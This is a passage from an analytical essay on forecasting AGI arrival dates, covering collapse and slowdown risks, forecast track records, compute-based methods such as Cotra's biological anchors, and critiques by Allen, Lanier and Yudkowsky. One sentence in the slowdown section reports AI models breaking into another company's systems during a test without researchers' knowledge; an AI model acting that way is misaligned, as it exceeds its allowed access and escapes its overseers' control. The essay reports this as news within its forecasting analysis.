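| | No interruption | 1% a year, ten-year stop | 1% a year, permanent end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 5 years | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| AGI within 16 years | 50% | 47% | 47% |
| AGI within 50 years | 89% | 86% | 76% |
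| AGI ever | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Median wait | 16 years | 17.4 years | 17.9 years |

The first row hardly changes because a risk of 1% a year adds up to little over five years. A collapse after AGI arrives also makes no difference to the arrival date. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 can therefore largely ignore this kind of disaster when choosing a date, even if they consider it a serious danger.

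The same small risk of collapse that moves one of the survey's medians by two years has a much larger effect on more distant dates. The median date for automating every occupation, 2098, is 72 years away, which corresponds to a rate of 0.0096 a year, slightly less than the rate for the collapse. Including the risk lowers the chance that full automation ever arrives to 49%, so there is no year by which it has even odds of arriving.

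The median wait for AGI is almost the same whether research stops for ten years or permanently, because in both cases, if research stops early, AGI has not arrived by about year 16. The two cases differ more in the long run, because paused research eventually resumes and reaches AGI. The median is therefore a poor guide to how much permanent disasters matter.

The model also shows that comparing the panel's median with AI Impacts' can be misleading. Someone who accepts the rates above, including the permanent collapse, would give a median of 16 years if nothing interrupts research, about 18 years with no condition, and only 13 years if AGI arrives. The last median is the shortest because the futures in which AGI arrives are mostly those in which it arrives before the collapse.

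All of this assumes that progress has no effect on the chance of an interruption. If rapid progress frightens governments into stopping research, the futures without an interruption are disproportionately those in which progress is slow. A respondent who takes the survey's instruction literally would imagine those slow futures, and so give a later date than someone who imagines current research continuing with nobody able to stop it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses this difference between a conditional forecast (what to expect if something turns out to be true) and a causal one (what would happen if someone made it true). The surveys ask for conditional forecasts, which readers often mistake for causal ones.

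### Whether 1% a year is reasonable

A rate of 1% a year means a 63% chance that research ends permanently within a century, which is very pessimistic. At a tenth of that rate, the chance that AGI ever arrives would be 98% and the median would move by about two months.

Published estimates don't settle the rate, mainly because most of them concern disasters that AI itself would cause. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at about 10%, or roughly 1% a year. But an AI able to kill everyone would probably already be at or above human level, and a catastrophe that AGI causes can't prevent AGI from arriving. So adding Hinton's figure to the calculation as a competing risk would be a mistake.

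The AI Impacts surveys have the same limitation. The median respondent in 2024 gave a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Several versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, including one limited to the next 100 years, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A 5% chance over a century is about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of the assumed rate.

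Another survey covers smaller disasters. According to NDTV, more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of AI causing over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, unless the world adopts more safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, apparently about the same survey, gives a 21.5% chance of harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone. The two figures must measure different things, since the chance of any catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of one type. Either way, the threshold is far too low to tell us whether research will be interrupted. A $100 billion loss would not end AI research, since it is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning per year by July 2026.

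None of these estimates covers the disasters that would matter most here, such as a nuclear war that destroyed the chip industry before AGI arrived, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders try to allow for political disruption in their estimate for 2043. The assumed 1% is best read as a test of how much a collapse could matter.

### Deliberate slowing

In 2026 the most likely interruption was a decision to slow down. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was open to slowing development. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, then publicly called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models.

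Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November he was calling for a pause until safety and security had greatly improved.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training during 2026, but AI development continued. In late November, the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. OpenAI had also proposed measuring the pace of development by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Companies that agreed to limit progress could use such a score to check whether they were keeping to the agreement.

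Such an agreement faces obstacles. The US government has refused to slow AI development, and NDTV describes the United States and China as being in a race that companies cannot leave without their governments. Researchers are also divided. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, almost 40% favoured slowing the most advanced systems. A month later Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The samples and questions differ, so the results may not show a trend, and none of the surveys measures how likely governments are to act.

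In a timeline, a slowdown usually acts as a delay or a lower rate of progress. If every leading laboratory worked at half speed for four years, AGI would come up to two years later. A halt to training might delay AGI by less than the length of the halt, because researchers could keep improving methods and companies could keep building data centres. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in the summer of 2026 with a more drastic plan. Kommersant's *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ* describes the plan as an international deal that temporarily stops training of the most powerful models and makes it possible to shut down data centres and chip factories quickly if someone breaks the deal.

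Random disasters hardly affect forecasts of near dates, but deliberate slowing affects them most. A war does not become likelier in 2028 because AGI is expected in 2029, but a pause might, since calls to slow down grew loud after capable systems caused alarming incidents. Some forecasters now state this condition. The blogger thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that "if we do nothing to slow down", it would be surprising not to have something close to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, and that pacing or a pause would make the timelines longer. This is more informative than the wording about disruption, because readers can supply their own estimate of whether a slowdown will happen.

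### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasts of steps towards AGI can already be scored, though forecasts of AGI itself cannot. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares various groups' predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Benjamin Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also scores his own forecasts and finds that most of them predicted slower progress than occurred.

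By his reckoning, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic: what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18. Some of the misses were large:

- **Difficult mathematics.** In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level he had expected around 2030.
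- **Competitive programming.** He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average of the other forecasters. AI had reached 53% a year before that.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It passed $100 billion by July.

Researchers' forecasts were especially poor for unsolved mathematics. In the survey that produced the 2042 date, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate the result. In November, thezvi reported that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Oddly, researchers expected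 AI to solve such a problem 12 years after machines could do every task better than human workers. The two dates may be consistent, since no human had solved those problems either, but respondents seem not to have pictured a machine at that level very concretely.

The claim that "almost everyone" was too slow needs some qualification. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, examined a separate set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found the medians fairly accurate. On FrontierMath, the median prediction was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI also judged the forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, fairly close, though a later correction put the result at 72.6%, compared with a prediction of 60%. The one clear failure was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too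 low. Good forecasts were therefore possible, but forecasters still erred in the direction Todd describes, by underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this estimate to 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

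He gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. Second, he misjudged how scores grow. On a trend of steady doubling, a score of 10% rises to 20% in the time a score of 2% takes to reach 4%, but he had tended to expect the 10% to rise only to 12%.

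This record is a reason to suspect that the forecasting panel's AGI dates are also too late. The panel's superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.5 hours. METR's measurement for one model was already 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed. But it would be unsafe to shift the AGI date by the size of these errors, because forecasters, Todd included, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The panel's definition of AGI also sets requirements for every non-physical occupation and for the cost of labour, which depend on abilities that a mathematics test does not measure.

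## Forecasts from the growth of computing power: Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra

Since the 1980s, a few forecasters have predicted when human-level AI will arrive using a method whose steps anyone can check, whereas survey respondents don't have to explain their dates. They estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, extrapolate the growth in available computing power, and find the year when it will be enough. Nobody has built human-level AI, so the computing power it needs can't be measured directly, and most of them based their estimate on the human brain.

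### Dates from brain-sized computers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because engineers had learned to imitate much of what it does. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Computer-vision programs needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need to carry out about 10⁹ instructions a second to do the retina's job. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

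Moravec published this version in 1998, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children*, he had estimated 10¹³ and expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both estimates assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does, an assumption nobody could check.

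Moravec expected software to keep pace with hardware, and he blamed AI's slow progress on weak machines. Computers became much cheaper between about 1960 and 1990, but laboratories used the savings to buy more of them, so a typical AI program still ran at only about a million instructions a second. Moravec considered that less computing power than an insect has. If he was right, many ideas that seemed to have failed had never been tested on powerful enough computers.

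The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted how much computation $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards. The curve keeps rising through five kinds of machine, from mechanical calculators to chips, which he took as evidence that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. He expected human-level AI only in 2029, because the software would take longer. He assumed that the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain with ever better scanners, and later defended this assumption against Paul Allen. He dated the singularity to 2045 by extending the curve to a year in which newly created machine intelligence would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

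Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in a 1993 talk that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might happen without programmers writing a mind from scratch, since large computer networks might "wake up" or people might become superhuman through close links with computers.

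Vinge also explained how his forecast could fail. People might be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated machines, or single neurons might compute so much that the hardware of 1993 was ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every two years, a shortfall of that size takes 66 years to make up.

Later estimates of the brain's speed still vary widely. Joseph Carlsmith surveyed the estimation methods in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match what the brain does, but he found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes about 27 years to grow from the low end of that range to the high end.

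### The date formula

The whole method fits on one line:

years = log(needed / available) / log(yearly growth)

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies often don't disclose these figures, so newer models may have used more. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP. Training compute would then have to grow 2,000-fold. Compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate this would take log 2,000 / log 5, or 4.7 years. If better methods also make each FLOP three times as useful every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the time falls to 2.8 years.

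| What grows | Growth per year | Wait | Extra wait if AI needs ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and methods | 15x | 2.8 years | 0.9 years |
| Compute only | 5x | 4.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Compute only, slower | 2x | 11 years | 3.3 years |

At the fastest growth rate in the table, a tenfold error in the estimated computing requirement moves the forecast date by less than a year. Expecting 15-fold annual growth and getting twofold growth moves it by eight years. Forecasters' effort is therefore better spent on estimating growth rates than on estimating the brain's computing power.

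The formula gives the year when somebody could afford to train the system. It assumes that somebody will know how, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a necessary idea hasn't been discovered yet.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is the most detailed forecast of this kind. It concerns "transformative AI", which she defined in a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The definition depends on economic effects, so an AGI that nobody was allowed to use would not meet it.

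Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, which takes far more computation. She assumed that the methods of 2020 would be good enough if the model was large enough, and used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how large. Epoch AI summarises them as follows:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
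|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like speed, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
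| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to reproduce. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, which at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, because human technology is usually less efficient than nature and because a very low figure would imply that systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative, which they plainly weren't.

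The neural-network anchors multiply the brain's speed by the amount of experience the model needs. That amount depends on the "effective horizon length", or how much data it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A few seconds' worth of text is enough to tell whether a model has become better at predicting the next word, but it might take years to tell whether it has become better at running a company. Cotra considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

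For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with a nervous system that did about as much computation as that of a nematode, a tiny worm.

Cotra then estimated when somebody could pay for this much computation. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. Better methods would halve the compute needed roughly every two to three years, up to a maximum gain of 100-fold to 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

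Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Like the survey dates, this forecast is conditional, because she did not try to model "exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research", as a reader quotes her in a comment on her 2022 post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. In that post she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She was now using a lower bar, AI that could take over AI research itself, and thought training with quick feedback was more likely to be enough.

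### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so we can't infer how much one will need from how much the other uses. Similarly, nobody in 1900 could have used the amount pigeons eat to predict when people would fly. The amount of computation an AI system needs depends on what its designers understand, and it can drop suddenly when they find a new approach. Yudkowsky expected AI well before the 2050s, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he offered few numbers.

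One input to Cotra's forecast was her estimate that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, observed that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Comparisons that change so little over time can provide little evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

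*Bio Anchors*, a wiki page that quotes Astral Codex Ten, brings up Platt's remark again to cast suspicion on the date itself, since Cotra's 2020 report, with a median of 2052, also put strong AI about thirty years away. But her 2022 revision does not fit this pattern, because its median was only 18 years away.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he argued that it was still useful for setting bounds. If an enormous model trained with 2020 methods would be enough, then the year in which somebody can afford to train it is a latest date, and better designs can only make AI arrive sooner. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't support using the median as a best guess, because it gives only a latest date. It also assumes that 2020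 methods would be enough, which the anchors don't establish.

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, defends more of the report. It argues that no new paradigm has emerged, that progress has come from more compute, as Cotra expected, and that her strangest anchors had little effect on the forecast because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the dates.

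*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the review, finds that cancellation alarming. It gives the example of an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth from a range whose bottom end assumes the return of Christ and whose top end assumes the arrival of aliens. The average looks sensible, but nobody should trust the economist. The reply also claims that a shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted did happen when companies began to let models compute for longer before they answer. A commenter on the reply disagreed, arguing that this soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace ever larger training runs.

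According to the reply, Yudkowsky won the dispute. He was probably right about the direction of the error, although transformative AI has not arrived, so strictly neither forecast has failed. His reason has held up less well, because most of the progress since 2020 came from scaling up and refining methods that Cotra had already considered. The anchors remain untested. Nobody will know whether 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP was a good estimate until somebody trains a transformative system, and even that might not settle the question.

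### How the growth rates turned out

Effective compute grew far faster than Cotra expected. The February 2026 review gives 10.7-fold growth a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) gives about 12-fold, compared with 2.5-fold in Tom Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's. The expected 2.5-fold growth fits the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, while the 3.6-fold figure may include the rapid rise in spending she expected before then.

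Cotra underestimated growth in the cost of training far more than growth in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that computing power per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, while Cotra's assumption amounts to 1.32-fold. The cost of training has been climbing 3.5-fold a year, but she expected 1.4-fold from 2025 onwards. She was much closer on the earlier scale-up. Growth in training compute may have slowed recently, but this would barely show in the trend, which starts in 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* remarks that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Total chip sales are growing only 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate and methods did not improve, the illustrative wait of 4.7 years would become 8.3.

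The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra said she had studied least. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 a program could match the 2012 system AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on a transformative model than on a simple benchmark. At her rate, methods become about five times as efficient in six years, compared with 729 times at threefold progress a year. Her adjustment accounts for less than a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale, and the rest comes from the study's low estimate. According to the February 2026 review, easy tasks like AlexNet's show slower progress because researchers have already found the obvious improvements.

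The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed this weakness at the time. He mainly complained that Cotra's model just restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue, but he added that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

Even now, nobody knows the rate with much confidence. Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months corresponds to 2.8-fold progress a year. More recent estimates go higher:

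- *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the cost of running models on benchmarks, which has fallen five- to tenfold a year. With only open models, and after removing the effect of cheaper chips, about threefold is left.
- Eli Lifland's best guess, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, is about 6.3-fold.
- The *least understood driver* article gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, once the training that follows the initial run counts too.
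- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the least compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the first estimate in this list with Ho and colleagues' estimate and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The halving times are seven and a half, eight and six months, respectively. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first figure comes from the cost of running models, the second from the compute used to train them, and the third from a chief executive's impression.

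The highest estimate is the least relevant to the date formula. A laboratory that is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. But whoever trains the first human-level system will have no better system to copy. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's methods a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that.

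Cotra's anchors are much closer at the new rates. They are measured in FLOP using 2020 methods. After five years of threefold annual progress in methods, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹, which is already past the lifetime anchor. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon anchor two and a half years after Grok 4's release in mid-2025, the medium-horizon anchor after four and a half years, and the evolution anchor after ten. If it only doubled each year, reaching these three anchors would take 10, 18 and 40 years. The ten-year figure for the evolution anchor is unrealistic, because costs that rise 3.5-fold a year would multiply by more than 250,000 in that time.

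The February 2026 review reports that Davidson's model, with corrected growth rates, gives AGI in 2030, "which matches the current vibes". But in Crox's own account, the new growth rates alone move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to late 2028, Crox also had to assume that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he calls hard to ground in evidence. His average over several scenarios is 2030. Correcting one neglected input was therefore not enough to make Cotra's method accurate. The forecast also depends on that uncertain assumption, and its accuracy is judged by agreement with current opinion.

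### What brain-scale hardware brought

In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, for about $1,600. It performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, close to Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ for the brain, so his forecast of cheap brain-scale computers in the 2020s was about right. Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic by his own estimate of the brain, 10¹⁶ operations a second. In 2022, $1,000 bought about a two-hundredth of that, though the gap is smaller in the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems use.

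The card did not give its buyers a human-level mind, because a computer as fast as a brain can at best run such a mind, and somebody has to produce it first. A machine with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 16,000 years to repeat the training of Grok 4. Although that training took 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 32 years, the economy still doesn't double every two and a half years.

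Moravec was right that weak computers had held the field back. Epoch AI points out that researchers proposed many of deep learning's successful methods decades before they had enough compute to make them competitive. But systems trained with the same amount of compute can perform very differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released in 2020. Because of five years of work on methods and data, it does substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

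## Paul Allen's argument that software complexity slows progress

Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to arrive about a decade after the hardware, once engineers had learned from brain scans how the brain works. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay in *MIT Technology Review*. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both at length.

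Allen and Greaves questioned whether computer hardware would keep improving as Kurzweil projected, because a past trend is not a physical law. But their main objection applied even if it did. Human-level AI needs new software, not just faster computers to run existing programs. They thought nobody could write that software without first understanding how human thought works, which science had barely begun to do.

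The reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* comes down to these steps:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. People can get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely to succeed by 2045.

Allen and Greaves argued that understanding of the brain advances in irregular bursts, such as the unpredictable discovery of neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. They also thought that the work gets harder as it goes on, which they called the complexity brake. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of notes on such arguments, quotes them as saying that scientists who go deeper into a natural system need ever more specialised knowledge and complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, that the closer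 we look at the brain, the more variation we find in it. Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find is a little different. In his examples researchers use up the easy improvements, whereas Allen and Greaves describe work that grows as people do it, because every answer also raises new questions.

They thought copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan shows the brain's parts but not how they behave. They compared this to simulating a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy, an analogy that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They also thought AI research was nowhere near building a mind from scratch and was slowed by the same problem.

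AI Impacts objects that Allen's essay contains no measure of how fast understanding grows or how much of it AI needs. This is a serious gap because the complexity brake only slows progress, so its effect on the date depends on how much understanding is still missing. If human-level AI takes very little understanding of the brain, the brake could be real but cause little delay.

### Lanier on brittle software

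Eleven years earlier, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, had made a different complaint about software. In *ONE HALF A MANIFESTO*, Lanier (2000) argued that programs were not getting better as computers got faster. If anything, he saw a "reverse Moore's Law", with software growing slower and more bloated until it used up each new machine's extra power. One of his laptops had taken about an hour to index its files for searching, but ten years later a far more powerful laptop had to run the indexing overnight.

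Part of the explanation is that a program's work can grow faster than the number of files it handles. Suppose that a program compares every file with every other file. Ten times as many files means about a hundred times as many comparisons, so a computer that is ten times as fast still takes ten times as long. Lanier also pointed out that the parts of a computer improve at different rates. The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections through which computers read them, so data had to wait to be read. The example is a bit misleading about software, since the overnight run presumably covered far more files. Lanier admitted that he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

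Lanier put more weight on brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so one small mistake can stop a whole program. Large programs also fill up with old code that other code relies on, and programmers have to work around its quirks whenever they add a new part. Programmers in a hurry also leave difficulties for whoever comes next. He saw no evidence that faster chips could overcome these problems without new ideas that nobody could foresee.

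He left open whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because the difficulty is inherent in software. This matters for Good's argument because an AI that programs better than people would soon fix badly written code, but it would face any inherent difficulty just as people do.

Lanier considered a scenario in which Moore's law lets a neural network grow until it has an insight and rewrites its own operating system. He was sceptical because, in every example he knew, a layer of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. For example, germs soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

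### Kurzweil's reply and the short genome

Kurzweil defended his trends by comparing them to the laws of gases. A gas as a whole behaves very predictably even though nobody can predict where one molecule will go, and he thought computing as a whole was similarly predictable even though individual projects were not.

This is a reasonable defence of the hardware curve, but Allen and Greaves were mainly worried about understanding, for which nobody has a curve. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) grants Kurzweil one good example, the project to decode the human genome, which looked hopelessly late until better technology allowed it to finish years ahead of schedule. But that project consisted of reading out genetic text, which better machines speed up directly. The complexity brake concerns the separate job of working out what the text does.

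Kurzweil took Allen to be claiming that every circuit in the brain has its own design. His more interesting reply was that the genome is too small to hold so many designs. He had given figures in *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, an earlier answer to Lanier published by Edge. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, or 23 million with the repetition removed, which was less than Microsoft Word took up at the time. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. Since 23 million bytes is 184 million bits, the genome has roughly one bit for every 540,000 connections.

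The genome must therefore contain rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly, rather than a wiring diagram, while chance and experience settle the details. Kurzweil estimated that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about a billion copies of the same sort of pattern recogniser. If so, engineers would not have to work out each circuit separately, and the task would be smaller than the number of connections suggests.

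But a short design can be very hard to find. A common kind of encryption key is 16 bytes long, and a computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Kurzweil was not proposing a blind search, since scientists can study living brains and read the genome. Still, the genome's instructions only work inside a cell that already has the machinery to carry them out, and a rule that the brain applies a billion times can have consequences that nobody would guess from reading it. The size of the genome limits how long the design is, but it doesn't limit how long people would take to discover it, which is what Kurzweil's argument required.

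He conceded that experience adds a great deal of information to the brain, and remarked in passing that AI systems can learn too. This point turned out to be much more important than the size of the genome.

### Training instead of writing

Allen and Kurzweil agreed that somebody would have to understand the brain fairly well before writing human-level software, but disagreed about how soon that would happen. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected their shared assumption, though he was thinking of brain scans, which might let people simulate a system they didn't understand.

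Instead, engineers wrote fairly short programs that train large networks, so nobody had to write down the rules of grammar or a procedure for finding bugs. Training set the values of all 175 billion parameters in GPT-3. Researchers needed years of work and a lot of trial and error to learn how to train such a network well, but they did not need a theory of human cognition. They were building from scratch, and the complexity brake was much weaker on that route than Allen and Greaves supposed. The two were still right that faster hardware would not be enough by itself.

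Training also addresses part of Lanier's complaint that software demands perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics". A trained network is statistical, so a language model can usually handle a misspelled request that would have caused an error in an older program. But the code the model writes runs on ordinary computers, where a missing bracket still breaks it.

The complexity brake still partly applies because training can replace understanding only where there are plenty of good examples or a way to score the system's attempts. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a high score, has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, this method is harder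 to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Choosing a new direction for research is one example.

Reliability is the other remaining problem. An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate the load that would bring it down. Nobody can calculate in the same way when a large neural network will fail, so developers test it on many cases and hope that real use resembles the tests. Allen and Greaves's argument about understanding therefore applies much more strongly to a standard for AGI that requires dependable work in every occupation than to one that requires impressive results only some of the time.

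### What METR's time horizons measure

METR has the best-known measurements of how much training has improved AI at software work. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then runs the AI six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simple form the curve is

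p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

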